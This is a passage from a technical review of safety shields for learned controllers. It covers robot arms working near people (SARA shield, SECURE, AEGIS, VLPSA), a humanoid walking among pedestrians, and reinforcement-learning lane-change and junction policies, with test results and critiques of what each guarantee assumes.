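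Permitting contact raises the result from 59.2 to 82.3 per cent, which is most of the improvement over stopping at the last moment. This gain comes from a weaker safety requirement, since the stopping arm never touches anyone while moving. Distinguishing free contact from clamping adds another ten percentage points without raising any injury limit. The method based on reflected mass comes fairly close, but its safety calculation assumes that the person stands still.

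With sharp tools, SARA shield covered 92.5 per cent of the path, almost the same as with a blunt one. Distinguishing free contact from clamping helped just as much with the blunt tool as with sharp ones, which is hard to explain. The published limits for blunt tools are identical for both kinds of contact, so the distinction should hardly matter.

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated arm, so Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison on a physical Schunk arm while a person carried out the tasks beside it. With the limits for an edged tool, the arm covered 93.7 per cent of the path under SARA shield and 55.9 per cent under the stopping shield. Where clamping was possible, the arm continued slowly under SARA shield, but under the stopping shield it stopped and waited for the person to leave. The unshielded reference was again a simulation, because running the real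 arm without a shield would have been dangerous.

### Measuring the impacts

Thumm and colleagues tested clamping with a device that measures the force of an impact and can imitate the stiffness of different body parts. They entered the device's position as if it were a body part and let the arm hit it five times for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes. None of the 100 measurements exceeded the limit.

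ISO had no force limits for sharp tools, so the researchers calculated them from the energy limits with the standard's formula F = √(2KE), where K is the stiffness of the body part and E is the energy limit. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm, for example, 0.49 J corresponds to 271 N and 0.02 J to 55 N. For sharp tools, the test therefore shows that the shield keeps the impact within the chosen limits, but not that those limits prevent injury.

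SARA shield limits the peak force in the first half-second of contact. Its limit on impact energy does not prevent the arm from continuing to squeeze a trapped hand. For the tests, Thumm and colleagues added a force sensor that made the arm react within 100 ms. A real installation would also need some way to release a trapped person.

In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum with a mass between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, under energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J. The height of the swing shows how much energy the pendulum received. For instance, 0.4 J lifts a 4.1 kg pendulum by 1 cm. In 145 impacts, the pendulum never received more than the limit.

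Thumm and colleagues varied the pendulum's mass because an object absorbs the most energy when its mass matches the arm's reflected mass. In a perfectly elastic collision, the 4.1 kg pendulum would receive almost all the energy and the 1.1 kg one about two-thirds. At higher speeds the measured energy was far below the limit, possibly because the impacts were not fully elastic. Energy lost in the impact does not appear in the pendulum's swing, so the arm may have carried more energy than the pendulum received.

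### What the guarantee assumes about people

As with the stopping shield, the guarantee depends on accurate sensors and on a top speed for the human body. The sensors here are a motion-tracking system with bounded error and delay, and the top speed is 1.6 m/s instead of 2 m/s. To detect clamping, the program also needs a map of every fixed object that could trap someone.

A less obvious assumption is that people do not hurt themselves by moving into the arm. The limit of 1.6 m/s determines where a hand could be, but the energy check counts only the arm's motion. The ISO draft gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg, so at 1.6 m/s it carries 0.77 J, which exceeds the blunt limit even if the arm is standing still. No controller can prevent such an impact, and most work on power and force limiting makes the same assumption. The guarantee therefore covers the arm's contribution to a collision,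 which may be only part of the total.

Motion tracking usually requires markers on the body, which is impractical in many workplaces. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras instead. Neural networks estimate the positions of 13 joints and predict their movement over the next 0.4 s. The researchers compared the predictions with separate recordings and drew a sphere around each predicted joint, large enough to contain the true position in 99.99 per cent of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, gives a statistical guarantee only if new movements resemble the recorded ones.

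The median predicted region was 7.6 times smaller than under the worst-case assumption of 2 m/s. To estimate the risk, Thumm, Frei and colleagues placed recorded movements at random around a simulated arm on a set path, with a person in the arm's way for 2.3 minutes per hour. They calculated at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, with 99.999 per cent confidence. The bound for the worst-case method was lower, at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so using the smaller regions reduced safety somewhat.

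These tests applied only the rule that forbids contact with a moving arm. In every trial on a physical Franka arm, the robot stopped before the person could reach it. The computation typically took 66 ms, during which a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 13 cm.

### Energy limits and learned controllers

*Human-Robot Gym* provides the main evidence on how this family of shields works with reinforcement learning, although its handover tasks use the older limit of 5 mm/s. The paper reports training policies on six simulated tasks, with the shield checking the arm 25 times per action. The policies learned to reach a target and to pick up and place objects, in one case with nearly 100 per cent success. They had some success at lifting a board with a person and at handing over an object, but did not learn to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person.

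The evaluation attributes these differences to the difficulty of handling objects and responding to human movement. It includes no comparison without a shield, so it is unclear how the slow approach affected the handovers.

The lifting task also tested how well policies work with unfamiliar people. Policies trained on seven recordings of human movement performed only slightly worse on two new ones. This is encouraging for policies like the one that learned to go around a person from a single recording, though all nine recordings showed the same task.

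*ContactRL* (2025) applies an energy limit directly to a policy trained with reinforcement learning for contact tasks. Its shield uses action projection to limit the kinetic energy, ½mv², at the arm's tip so that the contact force stays below 50 N. But the energy limit determines the force only if the stiffness is known. At a stiffness of 75 N/mm, 0.017 J produces a force of 50 N, but the same energy produces 71 N against a surface twice as stiff.

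Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, checked the motions of a robot on a working production line against SARA shield's energy limits, but only offline. Two arms inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them, using both learned controllers and pre-programmed movements. They produced 108 motors in just over five hours without a safety fence. A separate neural network monitored the surroundings, slowing the arms to 70 per cent of normal speed when someone approached and stopping them when someone entered the workspace.

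At the reduced speed, Kim and colleagues calculated a peak energy of 0.295 J, which is below the limit for a blunt impact on a hand but 2.7 times the limit for the face. They considered contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below head height, and estimated that slowing to 43 per cent of normal speed would meet the face limit. Their calculation covers only blunt contact with a body part that is free to move. One arm carries a soldering iron, and 0.295 J is about 15 times the limit for a hand clamped by an edged tool. Energy limits also do not account for burns. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype without safety certification.

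### The current ISO 10218

Thumm and colleagues took their limits for blunt contact from a 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2, and ISO published the final version in 2025. Part 1 of the standard is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that integrate robots into workplaces. The revision absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification on collaborative robots, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. The Robot Report adds that Part 1 now includes cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety.

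Besides staying within an energy limit, a compliant installation needs safety functions that meet a performance level under another standard, ISO 13849-1, which limits how often they may fail dangerously. Collaborative robots commonly need level d, meaning fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The camera system met this figure in simulation, but the level also requires suitable hardware and protection against software faults, and the system has only one processing channel, with no backup if it fails. Thumm and colleagues call SARA shield certifiable, but their experiments test its motion and impacts, not its resistance to such faults.

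The standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), also excludes medical uses, healthcare, and situations where the public or non-working adults have access. A robot that feeds a patient or works among customers in a shop could use the same shield, but its designers would have to justify the injury limits on some other basis.

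## Shields for robots trained from demonstrations

Some safety rules are hard to write down, such as how close an arm may come before a particular person feels unsafe. Others change with the task. A robot picking up a bowl must touch the bowl but avoid the milk carton next to it. Shields for these cases learn the rule from people or use learned perception to find the obstacles, so their guarantees depend on trained components.

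In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let users define the safety rule by example. Their method, SECURE, trains a neural network as the control barrier function and uses it to check a policy trained by imitation. They tested it in simulation, on a robot arm holding a knife, and with 12 people working next to a robot that served coffee.

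### Learning a barrier from examples

SECURE takes its examples of safe states from demonstrations. People should not have to demonstrate collisions, so they show "near-dangerous" states instead, which form a band that the robot would have to cross before it could do harm. A cautious person can make this band as wide as they like. In the coffee task, a person moves an arm around the stationary robot to show which positions are too close, and tilts the cup to show which angles are too steep.

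The network learns a function h that should be positive in safe states and negative in the band. Training minimises

L = Σ max(−h(s), 0) over safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over near-dangerous states,

so a state adds to the loss only if h has the wrong sign there. If h is negative throughout the band, a robot that keeps h positive cannot reach the danger behind it.

For each action, the shield predicts the next state s′ and accepts the action if

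(h(s′) − h(s))/Δt + α(h(s)) ≥ 0.

This is the usual barrier condition for a system that moves in steps. For example, with α(h) = 2h and steps of 0.1 s, h may fall by at most a fifth in one step.

The policy produces a bell-shaped distribution of actions. The shield samples a batch of actions from it, discards those that fail the safety check and averages the rest, which keeps the result close to the policy's most likely actions. The average can be unsafe, for instance if half the remaining actions pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. In that case the shield uses the remaining action nearest to the average.

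If too few actions pass, the shield widens the distribution along the directions that lead towards danger. The distribution widens equally on both sides, so the next batch also contains more actions that lead away from the danger.

### Tests with a knife and a cup of coffee

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with two ways of learning from demonstrations without a shield. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each state. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy to maximise it. SECURE adds its shield to an AIRL policy.

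| Task | Behavioural cloning: success / danger | AIRL: success / danger | SECURE: success / danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car among 16 randomly moving cars | 17.9% / 65.7% | 46.8% / 75.4% | 49.2% / 4.2% |
| Simulated arm pushing a top-heavy block | 22.7% / 72.3% | 52.9% / 31.3% | 96.6% / 0% |
| Physical arm cutting tofu near a person's arm | 70% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 90% / 0% |

In the tofu task, the researchers gave the demonstrations themselves. They trained the barrier on 450 safe states and 450 in which the robot was close to a person's arm. With SECURE, the robot waited for the arm to move away and then continued cutting. The difference from the other methods is large, but the researchers tested each method in only ten episodes. A shield that failed in one episode out of four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten episodes without danger.

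The coffee study tested whether people without robotics training could teach the shield. The robot placed a cup on a table while the participant reached for one of four books and turned to certain pages. In the first session, which took less than an hour, each participant guided the arm through the task five times. The researchers replayed the motion, paused it at four points, and asked the participant to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. Each person provided 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states.

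In the second session, each participant worked beside the robot for 12 episodes. The policy in this session was trained by behavioural cloning. The policy and the barrier each used either that person's data or data pooled from all participants. The pooled policy with a personal barrier received the highest ratings, averaging 81.6 out of 105 for the task, 35.4 out of 42 for safety and 36.4 out of 42 for perceived safety. One participant described a personal barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Another found that with the pooled barrier, the robot avoided their arm even from far away.

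But the evidence for personal barriers is weak. With policies trained on one person's data, the pooled barrier scored higher than the personal one on all three ratings, and no comparison reached statistical significance. Every condition also included a shield, so the ratings do not show how safe people would have felt without one.

### Gaps in the learned barrier's proof

The proof requires h to be negative throughout the near-dangerous band, but the network learns from a limited number of examples. Yang and colleagues measured the resulting error on a simple problem with a known answer, in which a point moves past a round obstacle. They trained the network on 1,600 correctly labelled states and tested it on 9 million others, where it classified 4.1 per cent of the unsafe states as safe. Labels from real users are unlikely to be as accurate as the ones used in this test.

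They also report strong performance in simulation with up to half the labels wrong. This is hard to explain, because with equal numbers of safe and near-dangerous states, randomly flipping half the labels would leave no information in them.

Even a network that classified every example correctly might not define a safe set. In each state, the robot must also have an action that keeps it safe, and the loss does not test for this. In the coffee study, participants judged distances around a stationary robot, so their examples did not show how early a moving arm has to slow down. SECURE has no separate fallback and keeps widening the search if too few actions pass.

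In one simulated test, the rate of dangerous episodes for the car rose by 18 percentage points when the shield executed a randomly chosen accepted action instead of the average. Passing the check therefore did not guarantee that an action was safe, as it would have with a valid barrier function and an accurate model.

Yang and colleagues also tried training the barrier and the policy together, so that training would account for the available actions. The car then got into danger in 77.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 3.3 per cent when they trained the barrier first and left the third condition to the shield.

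SECURE's prediction of the next state is another weakness, because it assumes that each action has a single known outcome. Shields based on reachable sets instead allow for any human movement up to 1.6 or 2 m/s. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SECURE needs this predictive model and assumes every state in the task demonstrations is safe. They conclude that it offers "empirical safety assurances rather than absolute safety guarantees".

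A designer could combine SECURE with a hand-written shield that enforces a minimum distance between the robot and the person. The learned barrier would then add each person's preferences. A poor demonstration could make the robot unpleasant to work beside, but the hand-written shield would still enforce the minimum distance.

### Finding obstacles for general-purpose robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It learns mainly by imitating demonstrations. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a shield called AEGIS to one such model, π0.5, without retraining the model. AEGIS uses a formula for its barrier function but relies on learned perception to find the obstacle.

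First, a separate vision-language model identifies the one object most likely to be in the way, based on the scene and the instruction. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras supply a cloud of points on its surface. The program discards the 20 per cent of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it.

One ellipsoid encloses the gripper and another encloses the obstacle. The barrier function is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane touching the gripper's ellipsoid. While this distance is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The shield uses action projection to keep the distance positive, which takes about 0.36 ms per step.

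Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes in which an obstacle stands near the target or in the robot's path. The unshielded policy avoided collisions in 17.1 per cent of episodes and completed the task in 57.8 per cent. With AEGIS, these figures rose to 68.9 and 67.5 per cent. Task success improved partly because the robot no longer knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target.

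The shielded robot still collided with obstacles in 31 per cent of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to misidentified obstacles, errors in location, the removal of too many points, and parts of the arm that the shield does not protect. They also tested AEGIS on a physical arm in two tasks, but present the results only in a video and describe no people in the workspace.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that protects the whole robot arm and anything it holds. The shield maps occupied space with depth sensors, so it does not have to identify obstacles, and it removes from the map only the objects the robot is meant to handle. It then solves Poisson's equation to obtain a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. In two dimensions, this function would look like a membrane pinned down at the obstacles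 and pushed up everywhere else.

The shield checks this function at several hundred points on the arm. To cover the surface between the points, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between points. When the gripper picks something up, the shield adds points around the object.

Wilkinson and colleagues compared this shield with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, using a revised definition of collision and giving AEGIS the correct name of each obstacle:

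| Shield | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without protection for held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

AEGIS still had collisions in 27 per cent of episodes, so misnamed obstacles are probably not its main problem. VLPSA had a third as many collisions, but the robot completed fewer tasks. In some failures, the policy reached for an object that the shield was keeping it away from.

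This is also one of the few shields for such models tested with a person in the workspace. In a single continuous trial, a physical Franka arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout, and the arm resumed its task when the space was clear.

The guarantee holds only if the map covers every obstacle completely, and Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the sensors can miss hidden objects. The map updates 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 5 cm between updates. The program ignores sensor readings very close to the arm so that the arm does not try to avoid itself. A hand that close to the arm could therefore disappear from the map.

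### Following obstacles that move

AEGIS locates the obstacle once, at the start of each episode. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a shield with a fixed estimate of this kind after the obstacle had moved. The shield kept 82 per cent of its benefit when the obstacle was 25 mm from its original position, but only 28 per cent at 50 mm.

Agarwal's shield tracks the obstacle in the camera image and protects the gripper, wrist and forearm. Across six simulated conditions, most with a moving obstacle, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6 to 27.3 per cent. In physical tests, with a person carrying the obstacle, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 shielded episodes and 11 of 16 unshielded ones.

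In six of 624 simulated episodes, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name, and the shield protected the wrong object. But better perception would not have prevented most of the remaining collisions. In the condition with the largest displacement, the robot collided in 22.4 per cent of episodes with the shield, and in 18.4 per cent when the shield was also given the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The shield does not protect the elbow and upper arm, and its model of how the links move is approximate. If no movement satisfies the barrier condition, the program executes the policy's original action. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

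In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the object the policy is reaching for, so they don't have to name the obstacle. Vision-language-action models contain attention heads, components that weight different parts of the image. They found one in π0.5 whose weights usually indicate the target. Their shield reads these weights at every step and treats all other tracked objects as obstacles. If the weights don't clearly indicate a target, the shield treats every tracked object as an obstacle, and if no safe movement exists, the arm stops.

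In simulations with moving obstacles, the robot collided in about 27 per cent of episodes on average with this shield, compared with 71 per cent with one that located the obstacle only at the start. When the obstacles stood still, this shield often did slightly worse than the other, which had the advantage of exact information about the obstacle. The tests included no people, and Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin rather than a formal certificate.

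Reading the policy's attention also makes the shield dependent on the policy. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, the shield may stop protecting that object. In 80 episodes of long tasks, attention on the correct target early in the episode predicted success well, so the signal tends to be weakest when the policy is about to fail.

### Returning to the task after an intervention

A shield can also push a policy into situations that its demonstrations did not cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a physical Franka arm with a fixed obstacle in its path and no people nearby. Without a shield, the π0.5 policy hit the obstacle in every episode but still put a sponge in a basket in 30 per cent of them. An AEGIS-style shield prevented all the collisions, but the success rate fell to 5 per cent.

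The researchers then replaced 150 repetitive demonstrations with the same number of varied ones, in which the arm took curved or offset paths. Success with the shield rose to 65 per cent, even though none of the new demonstrations included an obstacle. Demonstrations of several ways around obstacles raised it to 75 per cent. Both policies still needed the shield, because without it they avoided collisions in only 80 and 65 per cent of episodes respectively, and less often with unfamiliar obstacles.

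Römer and colleagues avoid the problem by braking along the path that the policy planned. Their policies also learn from demonstrations, but the shield calculates reachable sets instead of using a learned safety function. In simulation and three physical tasks with people, it preserved task success and outperformed reactive shields, including control barrier functions, by up to 68 per cent. However, Huang and colleagues point out that braking cannot take the robot around something that stays in its path.

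### A walking robot among pedestrians

A humanoid robot cannot follow commands exactly, because its body sways and its feet land in slightly different places. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses about six minutes of walking data to train a model of these errors for a Unitree G1, a 1.3 m tall robot. The nominal controller, which is a route planner or a person with a joystick, requests a speed and direction, and the shield adjusts them before passing them to the walking controller. In some tests, the walking controller was a policy trained with reinforcement learning, not from demonstrations.

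The shield treats each cluster of points that the robot's laser scanner detects as a cylindrical obstacle with a radius of 0.3 m. The shield requires the expected value of the barrier function after each step to be at least a fraction α of its current value, and it leaves a larger margin when the predicted walking error varies more. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within K steps, and the program calculates α from that probability.

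With fixed obstacles, an ordinary barrier function that ignored walking errors either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long. SHIELD avoided the obstacles with less delay. Outdoors, an operator steered the robot towards pedestrians or let it stand until someone came too close. Yang, Werner and colleagues show the robot avoiding people but give no counts of trials or failures.

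The probability bound depends on the learned error model and on limits estimated from the recorded data. The proof covers only one obstacle, though the robot also avoided several in practice. Over longer walks, the risks allowed in successive intervals add up. The simulations used intervals of ten 0.01 s steps, so a minute contains 600 intervals. To keep the total risk over a minute below 5 per cent, a designer would have to allow less than 0.01 per cent per interval.

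The error model describes only how the robot departs from its commands. The calculation treats each obstacle as stationary during a step, so the bound does not account for a pedestrian who suddenly turns towards the robot.

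## Shields for reinforcement learning in lane changing

Driving was one of the first tasks on which researchers combined a shield with reinforcement learning. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a toy car learned to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel square. It moved 3 pixels per step, could turn by up to 7.5 degrees per step, and had eight sensors that detected walls closer than 60 pixels. A program synthesised a shield to prevent wall collisions in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

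This task is easy for a shield because the walls do not move. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 23 pixels, so a warning at 60 pixels leaves plenty of room to turn away. Changing lanes on a motorway is harder because its safety depends on what the drivers in two lanes do over the next few seconds.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) shield a policy trained with reinforcement learning. This policy is the nominal controller, and it chooses whether to change to the left lane, change to the right lane or stay in its lane. It observes the car's speed and acceleration, the distance to its goal, and the distance and relative speed of up to six vehicles within 150 m. The shield blocks manoeuvres that could lead to a collision. Its fallback is a cruise control that keeps a safe distance in the current lane.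 They ran all the tests in simulation, with recorded traffic.

### Where other vehicles could be

The shield uses a program called SPOT to calculate every position that each nearby vehicle could reach. The calculation starts from the vehicle's current position and speed and applies physical limits on its motion. Suppose a vehicle travels at 30 m/s and can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 26 and 34 m further on, and after two seconds between 44 and 76 m. The range grows from 8 m to 32 m because the effect of an unknown acceleration increases with the square of time.

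Traffic rules then remove part of the range. For example, SPOT assumes that nobody drives backwards on a motorway, so a vehicle that brakes to a stop stays there. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) also allows for road users hidden from the sensors. It describes its sets as containing all "acceptable" behaviour, so a driver who breaks an assumed rule can end up outside them.

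The shield also has to predict the motion of its own car. For each manoeuvre, a motion planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 s with different final speeds and sideways positions, and drops those that the car could not physically follow. A lane change takes 2 s. The planner then adds full braking at the end, and the manoeuvre has to pass a forward reachability check like the one for the robot arm. The braking is added only to prove that the car could still stop, and the car never carries it out.

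The shield is conservative if the physical limits are too wide and loses its guarantee if they are too narrow, so Krasowski and colleagues suggest testing the limits against real behaviour. They also acknowledge that in dense traffic, where the predicted areas leave little free space, the shielded car drives more cautiously than most people.

### Masking unsafe lane changes

The shield uses action masking. Without it, the policy gives each manoeuvre i the score

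log yᵢ − log(−log uᵢ)

and executes the one with the highest score. Here yᵢ expresses how strongly the policy prefers the manoeuvre, and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1 that makes the policy try different things. For a blocked manoeuvre, the shield sets the first term and uᵢ to zero. The score becomes minus infinity, so the policy can never select that manoeuvre.

Masking also avoids the problem of assigning a reward to a replaced action, because the car executes the manoeuvre that the policy selected.

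If no manoeuvre passes the safety check, the cruise control takes over. It stays far enough behind the vehicle ahead that the car can always stop, so its safety guarantee has no time limit. The policy cannot abandon a lane change halfway, because continuing is the only action the program allows until the car is close to the centre of the new lane.

### Results on recorded motorway traffic

The traffic came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Krasowski and colleagues split 5.1 hours of recordings from six locations into scenarios of about 12.5 s. They removed one vehicle from each scenario, and the policy had to drive from that vehicle's first position to its last. They trained the policy on 80 per cent of the scenarios and tested it on the rest.

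The policy earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision. It also lost points for following too closely, with a penalty of 10 at half the safe distance and 90 at a tenth. The researchers tried two kinds of neural network, a plain one and a recurrent one that can retain information from earlier observations.

| Policy | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no shield | 0.8% | 97.1% |
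| Recurrent network, no shield | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Plain network, with shield | 0% | 75.4% |
| Recurrent network, with shield | 0% | 87.5% |

The shielded policies always kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, although the human drivers in the recordings sometimes did not. The shielded policies' average speeds were almost the same as the human drivers'. They missed the goal more often than the unshielded policies, perhaps because a car that waits for a larger gap has little time to make up the delay in a 12-second scenario.

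Training with the shield took one million steps, compared with three million without it. But checking every manoeuvre made each step about 49 times slower, so training with the shield took 16 times as long overall.

The zeros in the table count only collisions that the controlled car caused. The other vehicles follow recorded paths, so they cannot react to the controlled car and may hit it from behind. Krasowski and colleagues excluded such cases, which is reasonable for judging the shield but leaves open how often a cautious car would be hit from behind in real traffic. The test also involved fewer lane changes than one would expect from the title. The trained policies changed lanes about once in five scenarios, and the human drivers about once in ten.

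### Driving without the shield

Krasowski and colleagues then switched the shield off for the policies they had trained with it. The recurrent network collided in 23 per cent of test scenarios and the plain one in 27 per cent, while policies trained without a shield collided in about 1 per cent. The policies trained with the shield also reached the goal less often, by 25 per cent for the recurrent network and 62 per cent for the plain one.

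They had never experienced the dangerous situations that carry large penalties, so they had not learned to avoid them. Masking probably contributes to this. While the shield blocks a manoeuvre, the policy's preference for it has no effect, so training provides no signal to reduce that preference.

Adding the shield to policies trained without one worked better. These policies caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87 per cent of scenarios, which matched the better of the two policies trained with the shield and beat the other by 12 percentage points. In a simulator, where crashes do no harm, it is therefore more efficient to train without the shield and add it afterwards, but a car that learns on real roads needs the shield during training.

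### Braking sets for urban junctions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) extended the shield to junctions. The learned policy chooses a lane, a direction at the next junction and one of seven accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s², which gives 63 combinations. It usually chooses again every 0.4 s.

An invariably safe braking set contains the positions and speeds from which the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead. The car must be within the speed limit and at least a safe distance behind every position that vehicle could occupy. For a lane change, the planned motion must meet this condition for the vehicles ahead in the current lane and for all vehicles in the new lane. Unlike the motorway shield, this shield can abort a lane change that has become unsafe.

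At junctions, the shield finds the conflict zones, where the car's path crosses a lane that another vehicle could take. It calculates the earliest time that vehicle could reach the zone and treats the zone as occupied from then on. For instance, a vehicle 30 m away and moving at 10 m/s would take 3 s at constant speed, but less than 1.8 s if it accelerated at 8 m/s², the limit assumed for all vehicles. The controlled car would therefore have to leave the zone before the earlier time.

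As a fallback, the car can either brake to a stop or accelerate out of the junction and then brake. The second option is useful when the car has already entered the junction and stopping would leave it in the path of crossing traffic.

The tests used about 4,800 scenarios from recordings of three junctions in Aachen. To see what each part of the shield contributed, the researchers also trained policies with only the lane check or only the junction check. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, with the collision rate in brackets.

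| Shield | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane check only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Junction check only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions but reached its goal in less than a third of scenarios. The lane check improved both safety and success at two junctions, probably because it left the policy with fewer and better options to explore. At Heckstraße both were slightly worse, but the difference in collisions was about three scenarios.

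Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low success rate mainly to conservative parameters. The shield also has little information about right of way, so it has to allow for a vehicle entering the junction even if that vehicle should wait. The researchers left out a fourth junction, where the shielded car mostly stopped and did not reach its goal. That junction had traffic lights and signs that the program did not take into account.

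They also removed pedestrians and cyclists, assumed that no vehicle was hidden, and dropped scenarios that began in an unsafe state or in which another vehicle suddenly appeared nearby at the start. As on the motorway, they did not count collisions caused by other drivers. The proof does not cover any of these situations, all of which a car would meet on a real street.

### The ABZ 2025 case study

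For ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk set a shared problem of making a learned controller for motorway driving safe. They supplied policies for one-lane and three-lane motorways in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. One kind had learned to drive fast, keep right and avoid collisions. The other, called adversarial, had been trained with rewards for crashing.

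*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield written as a short set of rules. The shield orders the car to slow down if the gap to the vehicle ahead is smaller than the distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published model of safe driving. The researchers used a model checker to verify that the rules give this order whenever they should, but they did not verify that slowing down always prevents a collision.

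The policies crashed 210 times in 400 runs without a shield and once in 800 runs with one. The adversarial policies crashed in all 200 of their unshielded runs. The ordinary policies crashed ten times in 200 unshielded runs, always on the three-lane road, so the totals are stronger evidence that the shield can restrain an adversarial policy than that it benefits an ordinary one.

The remaining crash happened because the shield could not observe every vehicle ahead. The simulator reports only the four closest vehicles ahead. On a three-lane road, all four can be in other lanes, and the shield then treats the car's own lane as free. In this run, the simulator reported the vehicle ahead only as the car overtook another, and the shield acted once a second. No crashes occurred when it acted twice a second, including in 50 additional runs. The faster response makes this kind of crash less likely,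 but the shield can still miss a vehicle in the car's lane.

A shield and a policy can also work badly together. One very cautious rule assumed that the car was at top speed and the vehicle ahead was standing still. With this rule, the ordinary policy covered about 80 m in 100 s on the single-lane road, compared with 970 m without a shield. The shield slowed the car until it could no longer detect the vehicle ahead, and the policy, which drove poorly on an empty road, then stopped the car. A less cautious shield that also made the car speed up when the gap was large raised the distance to 1.44 km.

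Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car with their shield never collides with the car ahead or behind in a single lane, however long the trip. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. The proof allows braking strength to vary between a minimum and a maximum, and reaction time to vary up to a limit.

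They tested the shield on a policy they had trained themselves. The policy drove flawlessly in the simulator's normal traffic, where other cars rarely brake hard. When the car ahead made an emergency stop and the policy's car could brake only at minimum strength, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the shield and in none with it. The average reward did not depend on whether the shield replaced an unsafe action with braking or with the policy's next-best safe action.

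Prebet and colleagues then trained a second policy in traffic with frequent emergency stops. It completed 1,000 test runs without crashing, even with no shield. But a program that searches the whole range of possible inputs for unsafe decisions found starting positions that led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with a braking car ahead. Training on dangerous situations made the policy much safer, but the policy still could not replace the shield.

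The simulator did not match the problem as written, which affects any shield tested in it. In the supplied policies, "brake" lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, the new target is 15 and the car still accelerates. Prebet and colleagues switched to direct braking for this reason. Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied policies, so their shield's command to slow down probably had the same flaw.

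Some starting positions led to a crash even when the car braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes came from a numerical error in the simulator, which calculates motion in short steps and holds the speed constant within each one, so a braking car travels slightly too far. With steps of a tenth of a second, a car braking from 30 m/s would overshoot by 1.5 m. Finer steps eliminated these crashes, but almost all the crashes caused by the policy remained.

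Two other shields for the same simulator use simpler rules. One, presented by Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, checks the policy's actions from best to worst and executes the first that keeps the time to collision at 2 s or more. They report that it effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency. But time to collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, so two cars at the same speed satisfy the rule however close they are. Each check also covers only the time until the next one, and passing it does not prove that a safe action will be available then.

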